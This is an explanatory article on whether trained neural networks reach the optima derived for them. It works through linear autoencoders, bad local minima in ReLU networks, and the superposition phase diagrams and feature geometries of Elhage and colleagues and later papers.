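# Predicting trained neural networks from the optimum: what toy models show

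## What does it mean to predict a trained network from its optimum?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and an algorithm changes the weights little by little to reduce it. Because no one sets the weights by hand, researchers usually learn what mechanism a network uses by analyzing the trained weights. For a handful of small tasks, they can also work out on paper which weights would minimize the loss. Those weights are a prediction, made before training, of what a trained network should look like inside.

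Inspecting a trained network can show what a mechanism does, but deriving the mechanism from the loss, where the derivation holds, also shows why it is there and which change to the task would replace it with another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) aims to explain very small networks in this way. It offers a theory of "when and why" a network stores more features (properties of the input that a network may represent) than it has dimensions, which the paper calls superposition. Such theories would be even more useful for large systems, which are much harder to inspect.

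### How training searches for a low loss

We can think of the weights as a position on a map and the loss as the height of the ground there. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts at a random position and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the ground falls most steeply. It stops at a critical point, where the ground is level because the gradient (the slope in every direction) is zero. The global optimum is the critical point with the lowest ground on the whole map. A local minimum is the bottom of some other hollow, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss, although better weights exist elsewhere. A saddle is a critical point where the ground falls in some directions and rises in others, as at a mountain pass.

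Where a training run ends can depend on where it starts. *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026) illustrates this with two runs on the same loss that start from different points. One reaches the global optimum, and the other settles in a local minimum. A computer draws the starting weights and the order of the training examples from a random-number generator. A number called the seed determines the generator's output, so runs with different seeds can end in different places.

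The trained network also depends on the optimization algorithm. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a few examples at a time, with a quasi-Newton method, which also estimates its curvature. When both methods fit the training data extensively, the quasi-Newton method reached deeper minima that stochastic gradient descent did not.

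Engineers often add a penalty on large weights to the loss, usually proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This is called weight decay, and it is a form of regularisation. The penalty changes the loss, so it can also change which weights are best.

### The procedure and the three claims

Predicting a network from its optimum takes five steps.

1. Fix the objective: write down the exact quantity that training will minimise, penalties included.
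2. Fix the constraints: the shape and size of the network, and which inputs occur how often.
3. Find the best solution under those constraints.
4. Train networks on the same objective under the same constraints, from several seeds.
5. Compare the trained networks with the prediction.

Saying that a trained network learned the optimal solution combines three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The derivation claim is that the solution calculated on paper is the best one available, which needs a proof. The loss claim is that the trained network's loss is as low as the calculation predicts, which needs a single measurement. The structure claim is that the trained weights have the predicted pattern, which needs an inspection of the weights. Each claim can hold while another fails, and there are examples of this even in the easiest case in the literature.

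### A case where the prediction is safe

That case is the linear autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow hidden layer. In the linear version, one weight matrix, the encoder, turns the input into a few hidden numbers, and another, the decoder, turns these into an output of the original size. The loss is the squared difference between input and output.

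*Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) describes all the critical points of this loss. At the minimum, the network projects the data onto the top principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, keeping as many as it has hidden units. Every other critical point is a saddle, so a training run that doesn't stall at a saddle can only end at a minimum that computes this projection. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) later proved that every local minimum is global in linear networks of any depth, though the deeper ones also have saddles where the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction.

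Suppose the input has three features that vary independently around zero, with variances of 4, 2 and 1, and the hidden layer has two units. Because the features are independent, they are also the principal directions. Baldi and Hornik's formula gives the loss at any critical point as the total variance, here 7, minus the variance of the features the network keeps. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) gives the number of independent directions in which the loss falls from each critical point. With both formulas, we can list every critical point in the example, along with its loss and the number of these directions.

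| Features kept | Loss | Directions of descent | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | global optimum |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | saddle |
| 1 only | 3 | 2 | saddle |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 2 | saddle |
| 2 only | 5 | 3 | saddle |
| 3 only | 6 | 4 | saddle |
| none | 7 | 6 | saddle |

The saddle with a loss of 2 shows why no bad local minimum can exist here. At this saddle, the network has kept feature 3 where it should have kept feature 2. If we rotate the direction it keeps from feature 3 towards feature 2 by an angle θ, the loss is 2 − sin²θ, which falls smoothly to 1 at 90 degrees. Any wrong choice of feature can be improved in the same way. However, the slope is zero at the saddle itself, so a training run that comes close may linger there. Baldi, in *Linear Learning*, pointed out that the saddles with the lowest loss are the hardest to leave, since they have the fewest directions in which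 the loss decreases.

The prediction specifies what the encoder and decoder do together, but not their individual weights. One network might store feature 1 in its first hidden unit and feature 2 in its second. Another might store their sum in the first unit and their difference in the second, with a decoder that recovers feature 1 as half the sum of the two units' values and feature 2 as half their difference. Both networks have the same outputs and the same loss. Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to produce a rather random-looking mixture of this sort, and they thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the link with principal components. Someone who looked for a unit devoted to feature 1 in such a network could wrongly conclude that the theory had failed.

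Weight decay narrows the set of optima. Feature 1 alone needs one encoder weight and one decoder weight. Without weight decay, any two weights whose product is 1 are optimal, such as 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. Kunin and colleagues show that weight decay of strength λ, if λ is smaller than the feature's variance, leaves only two optima, in which the weights are equal and their product is 1 − λ/variance. With λ = 1 and a variance of 4, the product is 0.75, so both weights are about 0.87 or both are about −0.87. If a feature's variance is smaller than λ, the optimal network drops it. In the three-feature example, λ = 3 would make the optimal network drop feature 2, even though an unused hidden unit could represent it.

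Kunin and colleagues came to the subject through a mistaken theorem. Plaut had published a theorem in 2018 that the principal directions can be recovered from a trained linear autoencoder's decoder by a standard matrix decomposition, and the accompanying experiments agreed. This was surprising, because the loss without a penalty does not determine those directions. Kunin and colleagues looked at the code and found that the training had used weight decay. The experiments had shown a real structure, but the theorem was wrong because its derivation left out the weight decay penalty. Kunin and colleagues then proved the result with the penalty included. They also trained autoencoders with ten hidden units on artificial twenty-dimensional data. All three claims hold in this case, and for many values of λ the trained networks lay so close to the predicted curve that Kunin and colleagues call the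 match visually perfect.

Equal penalties still allow the hidden units to mix by rotation. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) removed that freedom too by penalising each hidden unit by a different amount. They proved that at the optimum every unit then carries exactly one principal component, in order of importance, and that every local minimum is global. Gradient descent reaches this optimum, but very slowly, because the loss surface is a ring-shaped valley with steep sides and an almost level floor. Training quickly reaches the floor, which means that the network has found the right set of directions, and then moves slowly around the ring towards the right rotation. This second stage is slower with more hidden units, and it hardly shows in the training loss or in the loss on fresh data. For most of the run,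 the structure claim is therefore false even though the loss claim is very nearly true. When Bao and colleagues added a term to the update that accounts for rotation, the components appeared much faster, so the delay comes from the algorithm.

### What one nonlinearity changes

Linear networks can compute only linear functions, so practical networks put a nonlinear step between their layers. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. But even linear networks can have local minima if there are restrictions on which units connect, and *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) lists the belief that they never do as a misconception.

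Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, proved that even a very slight bend in the activation function can create bad local minima. They start with the best linear fit to the data. Each hidden unit adds a constant, its bias, to its input before applying the ReLU, and they choose the biases so that every ReLU receives a positive number on every training example. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the network computes exactly the linear fit on these data. Any small enough change to the weights keeps those numbers positive, so the network stays linear on the data and cannot improve on the best linear fit. The weights are therefore at a local minimum. Better weights exist further away, where some units are on for some examples and off for others, so the network is no longer linear on the data. The proof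 requires a single output, squared error, distinct data points, at least two hidden units and data that no linear function fits perfectly. Almost every real dataset meets that last condition, and the argument still works when the activation function's two slopes differ only very slightly.

The theorem establishes that bad minima exist, but not that training ends up in them. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often it does. A small ReLU network with known weights generates the target values, and a second network of the same size learns to imitate it, so copying the first network's weights gives a loss of exactly zero. For each size, they started gradient descent from 1,000 random positions. With fewer than six neurons, they found no bad local minima. With six, 0.3% of the runs got stuck in one; with ten, 34.6%; with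 twenty, 94%. In the six-neuron case, five of the trapped network's neurons had nearly copied their targets and only the last was badly off. Still, a researcher who trained one twenty-neuron network from one seed would most likely see the prediction fail, because gradient descent had not reached the optimum.

Far fewer runs got stuck when the learning network had one neuron more than it needed, and with two or more extra, up to a total of twenty, Safran and Shamir found no local minima. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that networks learning to solve physical equations never got stuck in a bad minimum in ten runs for each combination of objective, network size and algorithm, even with layers only five units wide. It also notes that proofs that rule out bad minima rest on assumptions such as linearity or extreme excess capacity, so realistic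 networks have to be tested by experiment. Larger networks may be safer in general. According to *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics*, local minima much worse than the optimum become vanishingly rare as the number of weights grows, and one that is nearly as good as the optimum is acceptable. These results are reassuring about the loss claim but do little for the structure claim, because two solutions with nearly the same loss can have quite different weights.

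A nonlinearity also makes the optimum harder to calculate on paper. For a linear network with one hidden layer every critical point is known, as *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (2019) points out, but no such list exists for nonlinear networks. Researchers have found several ways around this. Some write down a short list of plausible solutions and compute which has the lowest loss. Others replace the loss with a related quantity, the margin (the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one), for which they can prove what the best weights are. Others approximate, as Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) do in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*. They study a ReLU version of the autoencoder with 10,000 features, of which about 50 are active at a time, and treat the interference between features as random noise. This gives them a formula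 for the lowest loss and for how many features the network should represent. Their trained networks follow both predictions closely, but where the network represents every feature, its loss is slightly below the predicted minimum. No network can go below the true minimum, so this suggests that the formula slightly overestimates it. Guo and colleagues trace the gap to the finite size of the model and show that it disappears in the limit of very large models.

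## Do superposition networks follow the phase diagrams derived for them?

Elhage and colleagues worked from a short list of plausible solutions for their toy model of superposition, which is an autoencoder with a ReLU on its output. It squeezes an input x of n numbers, each standing for one feature, into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and then computes the output x':

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

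W is a weight matrix with one column per feature. Column Wᵢ is the vector that represents feature i in the hidden layer, and its length measures how strongly the network stores that feature. The transpose Wᵀ maps the hidden layer back to the features, and b is the vector of output biases.

The inputs are artificial. Each feature is zero most of the time, and when it is active its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues vary the sparsity S, the probability that a feature is zero, but the formulas are simpler in terms of p = 1 − S, the probability that it is active. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance and summed over features.

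### Why a ReLU makes sharing worthwhile

For the linear version of the model, the loss has roughly the form

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where I is importance and the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. Elhage and colleagues call what the network gains in the first sum by storing a feature at full length *feature benefit*. The second sum is *interference*, the error that arises because a feature's direction overlaps with another's. Take two equally important features and one hidden dimension. A network that keeps feature 1 and drops feature 2 has W = [1, 0] and a loss of 1. An antipodal pair, W = [1, −1], stores both at full length but has a loss of 2, all of it interference. A linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

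With the ReLU added, if only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the pair correctly outputs 1 for feature 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0 for feature 2. Negative interference therefore causes no error when only one feature is active. The pair makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², whereas a dropped feature causes an error whenever it is active, which happens with probability p. So for small enough p, the pair must have a lower expected error than dropping a feature.

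### Two features in one dimension

To find where superposition starts to have the lowest loss, Elhage and colleagues compared three solutions: W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and W = [1, −1]. Feature 1 has importance 1, and feature 2, the "extra" feature, has importance I. The notebook that accompanies the paper gives closed-form losses for the three solutions. The losses below are newly calculated from the model's definition.

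If the network drops feature 2, the best it can do is to output that feature's average, p/2, every time. The remaining error is the feature's variance, so the cost is I(p/3 − p²/4). The antipodal pair with zero bias makes errors only when both features are active. If the values are 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so both are off by 0.3, the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6, and the pair's cost is p²(1 + I)/6. It is the cheaper option when

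p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

This border holds for I up to 1. If the extra feature is more important than feature 1, the pair must have a lower loss than a network that drops feature 1, and the border is 4/(5 + 2I). When the features are equally important, the pair has the lower loss below p = 4/7 (about 0.57). When one is ten times as important as the other, the pair has the lower loss only below p = 0.16. The general formulas in an appendix by Guo and colleagues reduce to the same losses when the features are equally important.

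The border depends on whether the network has a bias. Without one, the network outputs 0 for a dropped feature, the loss from dropping it rises to Ip/3, and the border for I up to 1 moves to 2I/(1 + I). At equal importance the border is 1, so the pair has the lower loss however often the features are active. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with a bias but specify only the weights of their candidate solutions, and the paper's text does not make clear which of the two borders its theoretical diagram shows.

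### What the list of candidates leaves out

Both borders separate the listed candidates, so they mark a change in the true optimum only if the list contains it. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without a bias and found a solution missing from the list. When both features are important and often active, the best weights are about 0.71 each, with the same sign. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime.

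The linear theory explains this. If both weights have the same sign, no output is ever negative, so the ReLU has no effect and the network is linear. Without a bias, its loss is lowest when it stores the direction along which the data lie furthest from zero, which for two features that are never negative is their sum. At equal importance the loss is p/3 − p²/4, exactly the loss from dropping one feature and using the best bias.

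| p | Drop one feature, no bias | Drop one feature with the best bias, or store the sum with no bias | Antipodal pair, zero bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.110 | 0.120 |
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.098 | 0.270 |

So a network without a bias should switch from the pair to the sum at around p = 4/7, although comparing the three listed candidates puts the border at 1. McGrath also found that the weights at the true minima can differ in size from the listed ones. At p = 0.5, for example, making both of the pair's weights about 5% larger lowers its loss from 0.0833 to 0.0813. Allowing the weights to change size moves the crossover between the pair and the sum from 0.57 to about 0.58.

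For networks with a bias, the list errs in the other direction. At p = 0.6 and equal importance, dropping a feature (0.110) beats the standard pair (0.120), but a pair with weights of 0.89 and −0.89 and a bias of 0.15 on each output has an error of only 0.102. Dropping a feature is never optimal at equal importance, for any p below 1. A network with weights of 0.71 and −0.71 and both biases set to p/2 has, before the ReLU, exactly the same error as one that drops a feature. The ReLU then moves its negative outputs to zero, which is always closer to the truth. The border at 4/7 comes from the choice of candidates. In the real solution, the two features stay opposed while the weights shrink and the biases grow as p increases.

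### The derived and trained diagrams side by side

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of importance (from 0.1 to 10) and activation probability (from 1 down to 0.01), discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They coloured each point by how strongly the network stored the extra feature and how much that feature overlapped with the other. The trained map has the same three regions as the theoretical one, in which the network ignores the extra feature, stores it in superposition or gives it the dimension to itself. They conclude that the phase change is real, meaning that the best weights change discontinuously. In their theoretical model, this happens because the loss formulas for two candidate sets of weights cross.

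This is good evidence for the overall layout of the phase diagram and weaker evidence for its boundaries. McGrath reproduced the experiments, and his exact loss surfaces show that some of the transitions are smooth, with the minimum changing gradually from one arrangement to another as sparsity changes. He thinks this explains why the diagram from trained networks is blurry around the point where the three regions meet. The change from the pair to the confused-feature solution does appear to be abrupt. Some settings have two separate minima, and near a transition the better one can have a much smaller basin of attraction (the set of starting points from which training reaches it). Training can then reach the worse minimum even where the predicted boundary is correct.

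Kshitij Sachan reported, in another of the published comments, that Redwood Research had replicated the phase diagrams and that they looked quite different with other activation functions. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* repeats the two-feature experiment without a bias and with an adjustable amount of weight decay. Its theoretical map shows the best of four candidates, the usual three and a network with both weights at zero. The trained map is noisier, and the post describes the match as imperfect but "not too far off". The colours in the trained map depend only on the absolute sizes of the two weights, so a network that stores the sum would look much like an antipodal pair, and the map can't show whether trained networks found McGrath's extra solution.

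### Three features in two dimensions

With three features and two dimensions, each candidate can be described by the one direction in feature space that the network maps to zero. Elhage and colleagues compared four candidates, in which the network drops the extra feature, drops one of the two ordinary features, puts the extra feature in an antipodal pair with an ordinary one, or pairs the two ordinary features and gives the extra feature its own dimension.

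The losses from the two-feature case carry over. If the extra feature is less important than the others, it should share a dimension with one of them, and the pair's loss is p²(1 + I)/6. If it is more important, the two ordinary features should share, with a loss of p²/3. For sparse features, then, the extra feature should jump from a shared dimension to its own as its importance passes 1. For any importance above 1, pairing the ordinary features has the lowest loss of the listed candidates when p is below 4/7. The trained diagram again resembles the theoretical one, and Elhage and colleagues take the two together as a sign of a real phase change between strategies.

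They left out a fifth solution, in which all three features share the plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. The omission is harmless for features that are rarely active, even though the paper elsewhere describes this triangle as the optimal strategy for three equally important and equally sparse features. When two features at 120 degrees are both active, the average loss is 1/8, compared with 1/3 for an antipodal pair, but the triangle has three such pairs. With unit-length directions, zero bias and equal importance, its loss is 3p²/8 + p³/8, which is always more than the antipodal pair's p²/3. Changing the importance of the extra feature does not make the triangle the better solution, and adjusting lengths and biases changes the losses only by terms of order p³ or smaller, which are negligible for sparse features.

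The omission matters more when features are often active. At equal importance, a triangle with shorter directions and biases of p/2 does better than dropping a feature because, as in one dimension, the ReLU corrects the negative outputs. Some of the area that the four candidates assign to a dropped feature must therefore belong to some shared solution.

### Very many features

Comparing candidate solutions exactly soon becomes impractical as features are added. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives a closed formula for the loss and finds that regular polygons are critical points when there are two hidden dimensions, but this leaves open when a polygon is the global optimum. With thousands of features, statistics can replace the list of candidates, because each output receives small amounts of interference from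 so many other features that only the total matters.

In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) analysed this limit for equally important features, in a version of the model with separate encoding and decoding matrices. In a trained network with 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, every feature's effect on its own output was close to 1.29, every bias was close to −0.18, and the effects of features on each other's outputs looked like noise around zero. This uniformity across features increased with network size, up to 8,192 features. They then assumed this symmetry in the loss, which reduced the problem to three numbers: the strength of each feature's effect on its own output, the bias and the size of the noise.

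Training can set the strength and the bias freely. The noise has a floor, because n directions in m dimensions cannot all be perpendicular. Its variance, measured relative to the signal, is at least

(p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

which is the variance of a single feature multiplied by a factor for crowding. To show that a network can reach the floor, Cowsik and colleagues built weights by hand from a Hadamard matrix, a table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular. The resulting matrix has a fractal pattern that looks like a Persian rug. Once they had tuned the strength and the bias, its loss was essentially the same as that of trained networks over the full range of widths.

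Cowsik and colleagues conclude that training finds the optimal symmetric solution. This is well supported for the loss, but for the structure it holds only for the three summary numbers. Nothing like the rug's pattern appears in the trained weights, and the loss does not depend on that pattern. They also take the symmetry from observation, so their argument cannot rule out a better solution that treats identical features differently.

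In 2026, Guo and colleagues found solutions in which a network represents only some of its features, although nothing in the data distinguishes them from the rest. Their networks use the original model, with one shared matrix and equal importances, and have 10,000 features, of which an average of E = 50 are active at a time. When the hidden layer was narrow, some features had directions of substantial length and the others had directions of almost zero length. As the layer widened, the share of features represented rose continuously to 100%, unlike the jumps in the small diagrams.

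To predict it, they used what they call the partial random projection approximation, which works as follows.

1. Suppose that r of the n features have directions of equal length and equal biases, and that the others have none.
2. Charge each unrepresented feature its variance, as in the two-feature case.
3. For each represented feature, replace the interference from the others with Gaussian noise. The variance of the noise is the number of active represented features, times their mean squared value, times the smallest average squared overlap that r directions in m dimensions can have. When r is much larger than m, this overlap is about 1/m, the value for random directions.
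4. Find the length and bias that minimise the loss, and then the best r.

In their setup, an active feature's value averages 1. With 1,000 hidden units and directions for all 10,000 features, the formula in step 3 gives typical noise of about 0.25, which a modest negative bias can largely filter out. With 100 units, the noise is about 0.8, nearly as large as the signal, and the network does better if it drops features.

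The approximation also predicts the critical width at which every feature gets a direction. Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width, but representing it adds less loss as the layer widens. The critical width, where the two losses are equal, is E log(n/E) times a constant of order one. For E = 50 and n = 10,000, E log(n/E) is about 265. Guo and colleagues varied E and found that the critical points coincided once they rescaled the width by this formula.

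The loss follows the same division. Well below the critical width, the loss is roughly proportional to E and hardly depends on the width. Well above it, the loss falls as one over the width and grows roughly as E², which agrees with the scaling Cowsik and colleagues derived. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) had already reported a loss that scales roughly as one over the width in toy models with 10,240 features, and a similar trend in real language models.

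Guo and colleagues note that their Gaussian approximation overestimates how often large interference gets past the ReLU, which may help explain why their predicted loss is slightly too high. The approximation failed more clearly when they made some features active more often than others. For wide layers, it predicted that the loss would depend only on the average frequency. In trained networks, the loss fell as the frequencies became more unequal, because frequent features took up a larger share of the hidden layer and so received less interference. The derivation had assumed that all represented features get equal shares. When Guo and colleagues allowed the shares to differ, the corrected theory predicted the right direction of change for the lengths, biases and loss, but it gives quantitative predictions only when the frequencies are nearly equal.

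## Do trained networks find the best geometry for their features?

Guo and colleagues could treat interference as noise because each feature in their networks overlapped with thousands of others. In smaller networks, a feature overlaps with only a few others, so the loss depends on the exact angles between them. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks and found features at the corners of regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra, which they explained by analogy with electrons on a sphere.

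### Features as repelling points

The Thomson problem is to place a given number of electrons on a sphere so that their total electrical repulsion is as small as possible. Four electrons sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. Five form a triangular bipyramid, with three around the equator and one at each pole. Eight form a square antiprism, which looks like a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees.

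To turn the toy model into a problem of this kind, Elhage and colleagues group the inputs by how many features are active. If features are rare, inputs with a single active feature contribute most of the loss. When that feature has the value 1, the loss, summed over the features that could be active, is

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum is the error on the active feature, and the second is the interference it causes in the others. Three assumptions reduce this to a packing problem: all features are equally important, a fixed number of them have directions of length 1 while the rest have no direction, and all biases are zero. The first sum is then constant, and the second acts as a repulsion between points on a sphere.

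Electrons repel at any distance, but two features repel only if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, because the ReLU removes negative interference. In m dimensions, up to 2m directions can coexist without repulsion, and 2m directions can do so only as m antipodal pairs at right angles to one another. With fewer directions, several arrangements can have zero repulsion, as the triangle and the antipodal pair do for three features in a plane. The losses of those two arrangements differ only on inputs with several active features.

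The assumption of zero biases matters once there are more than 2m features. For example, if five features in a plane form a regular pentagon with directions of length 1 and zero biases, the repulsion adds up to 0.95, on a scale where dropping one feature adds 1 to the loss. A network would therefore gain almost nothing by storing the fifth feature. But according to the loss formula that Chen and colleagues derived, the best regular pentagon has directions of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28, and its loss is only 0.24 on the same scale. In this pentagon, an active feature passes 0.42 times its value to each neighbour. The bias cancels the first 0.28, so the neighbour's output stays at zero unless the active feature's value exceeds about two thirds.

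### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of the hidden layer feature i has to itself with its *feature dimensionality*:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a feature the network does not represent has a dimensionality of 0. The sum is easy to compute for regular shapes whose directions have length 1.

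| Shape | Squared overlaps, starting with the feature itself | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 1 + 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 1 + 0.095 + 0.095 + 0.655 + 0.655 = 5/2 | 2/5 |

In each of these shapes, the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions the shape occupies. The three features of a triangle, for example, share two dimensions. The formula squares the overlaps, so it ignores their sign. Two features that point in the same direction also have a dimensionality of 1/2 each, although a network that stores them this way cannot tell them apart. Dimensionality therefore measures how features share space, not the loss.

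### Fractions in a larger network

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 identical features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. Represented features have a length of about 1, so 30 divided by the sum of the squared lengths roughly gives the average number of dimensions per feature. This average fell as the features became rarer, but it stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity. At 1/2, the network stores 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs, the most it can store without positive interference.

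The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, 3/8 and 0. The first four match the shapes in the table, and 3/8 matches the square antiprism, which places eight features in three dimensions. The fraction alone does not identify the shape, since features at the corners of a cube would also have a dimensionality of 3/8. For a few networks, Elhage and colleagues therefore drew graphs that connect the features whose directions overlap.

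Some solutions to the Thomson problem were missing. Five features in a triangular bipyramid would each have a dimensionality of 3/5 if they shared three dimensions equally, but the networks had some features at 2/3 and others at 1/2. Elhage and colleagues point out that a triangular bipyramid consists of a triangle and an antipodal pair at right angles to it. The two groups do not overlap, so features in the triangle have a dimensionality of 2/3 and those in the pair have 1/2. A pentagonal bipyramid splits in the same way, into five features at 2/5 and two at 1/2. An octahedron splits into three antipodal pairs, so all six features have the same dimensionality, 1/2.

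Splitting into perpendicular groups probably helps because it limits how many features can interfere at once. Elhage and colleagues suggest that it may also explain why shapes from the three-dimensional Thomson problem appear in a 30-dimensional network, since the best arrangement in 30 dimensions may be a collection of small shapes at right angles to one another. In the experiment, training repeatedly produced a few regular shapes, but nobody calculated the lowest loss that 400 features in 30 dimensions could reach, so the experiment can't show that these shapes are the best ones. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might partly be a peculiarity of the toy model.

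### When the pentagon stops being best

Losses are easier to compare directly with five features in two dimensions. If the features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, the best solution Elhage and colleagues found is a regular pentagon. They then varied how often one feature was active. The other four moved away from it when it was active more often and closer to it when it was active less often. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the lowest-loss solution changed abruptly to two antipodal pairs at right angles, with the rare feature dropped.

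As in the phase diagrams, the change is abrupt because two loss curves cross. As the feature becomes rarer, dropping it adds less to the loss, so the loss of the two pairs falls steeply. The loss of the pentagon falls more slowly because most of it comes from the other four features.

Elhage and colleagues could plot both curves because gradient descent often finished in the wrong geometry. Some runs ended as pentagons where the two pairs had a lower loss, and others ended as pairs where the pentagon was better. Training had trouble moving from one geometry to another, much more so in two hidden dimensions than in three. To get clean results, they trained several times at each setting and kept the run with the lowest loss. The experiment is good evidence about which of the two geometries is better at each frequency, but a single run could easily end in the worse one.

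Similar failures occurred when features were correlated. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden dimensions on three pairs of features, where the two features in a pair are always active together. When the pairs were rarely active, the six features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the pairs became active more often, the networks stored the sum of a pair instead of its two members, first for one pair, then two, then all three. But some runs merged a pair even in the sparse setting, where Elhage and colleagues regard merging as an optimisation failure, so the same pattern in the weights can be the best solution at one frequency and a mistake at another.

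### Polygons as critical points

Chen and colleagues' loss formula holds in the limit of extreme sparsity, where each input has exactly one active feature with a random value between 0 and 1. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points. The features that form such a polygon have equal lengths, evenly spaced directions and equal biases, and any remaining features have zero length.

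The table below compares the losses, calculated with their formulas. Each row is for a different number of features. If the polygon has fewer corners than there are features, the network outputs the best constant for each dropped feature.

| Features | Square | Pentagon | Hexagon | Heptagon | Octagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | 0.057 | 0.016 | – | – | – |
| 6 | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.048 | – | – |
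| 7 | 0.128 | 0.096 | 0.084 | 0.083 | – |
| 8 | 0.151 | 0.123 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

With up to seven features, the regular polygon with a corner for every feature has the lowest loss. With eight, a heptagon that drops one feature and a hexagon that drops two both have lower loss than the octagon. For feature counts from 9 to 203 that are not multiples of four, Chen and colleagues found by computer that no regular polygon with a corner for every feature is even a critical point. The prediction that identical features always spread out evenly around the circle is therefore false.

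Only the square has been proved optimal. With four features, its loss is exactly zero, the lowest possible. A companion blog post, *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calls the hexagon the global minimum for six features but gives no proof. It acknowledges that nobody has shown the list of critical points to be complete, though it expresses confidence that the list contains all the important ones. The table gives exact losses, but only for regular polygons, so an irregular arrangement could have a lower loss.

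The extreme sparsity also limits how far these results carry over. Elhage and colleagues remark that their networks will not embed six independent features as a hexagon, which is the best known solution in Chen and colleagues' limit. Both findings can be right, because several features are sometimes active together in Elhage and colleagues' data. The pentagon experiment is a check on how much this matters. In the limit, a regular pentagon with one rarer feature, active r times as often as the others, has a loss of 0.237 × (4 + r)/5. Two antipodal pairs, which leave out the rarer feature, have a loss of r. The two losses are equal when r is about 0.2. Since adjusting the pentagon to the rarer feature can only lower its loss, that feature would have to be at least five times rarer than the others before the pairs were better. Elhage and colleagues found the crossover at about 2.5 times when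 features were active 5% of the time. This is probably because inputs with two active features raise the pentagon's loss more, since each of its features overlaps with all four others, while a feature in an antipodal pair overlaps with only one.

### Training that stops at a pentagon

Chen and colleagues also trained networks with six features on 1,000 examples and followed the weights. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and each level stretch matched one of the critical points they had listed. In one typical run, the network started close to a square with one corner switched off by a large negative bias. It settled into a complete square, and later one of the two unused directions grew into a fifth corner, forming a pentagon. The blog post claims that training pauses at a known polygon wherever it starts, but the experiments started only from samples from the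 probability distribution described below and from slightly disturbed squares, which Chen and colleagues chose to make the jumps easier to see. Only about a quarter of the 30 runs from disturbed squares made a jump.

No run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon has a lower loss. Chen and colleagues' calculations help explain why. When the sixth feature has zero length and its output is the best constant, the loss rises in every direction away from the pentagon, except for rotations, which don't change the loss. The pentagon is then a local minimum, with a loss 28% higher than the hexagon's, and gradient descent with small steps cannot leave it. A run could escape only if the noise of stochastic gradient descent carried it over the barrier, which Chen and colleagues say may happen, but with a low probability at each step.

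### When the best solution depends on the amount of data

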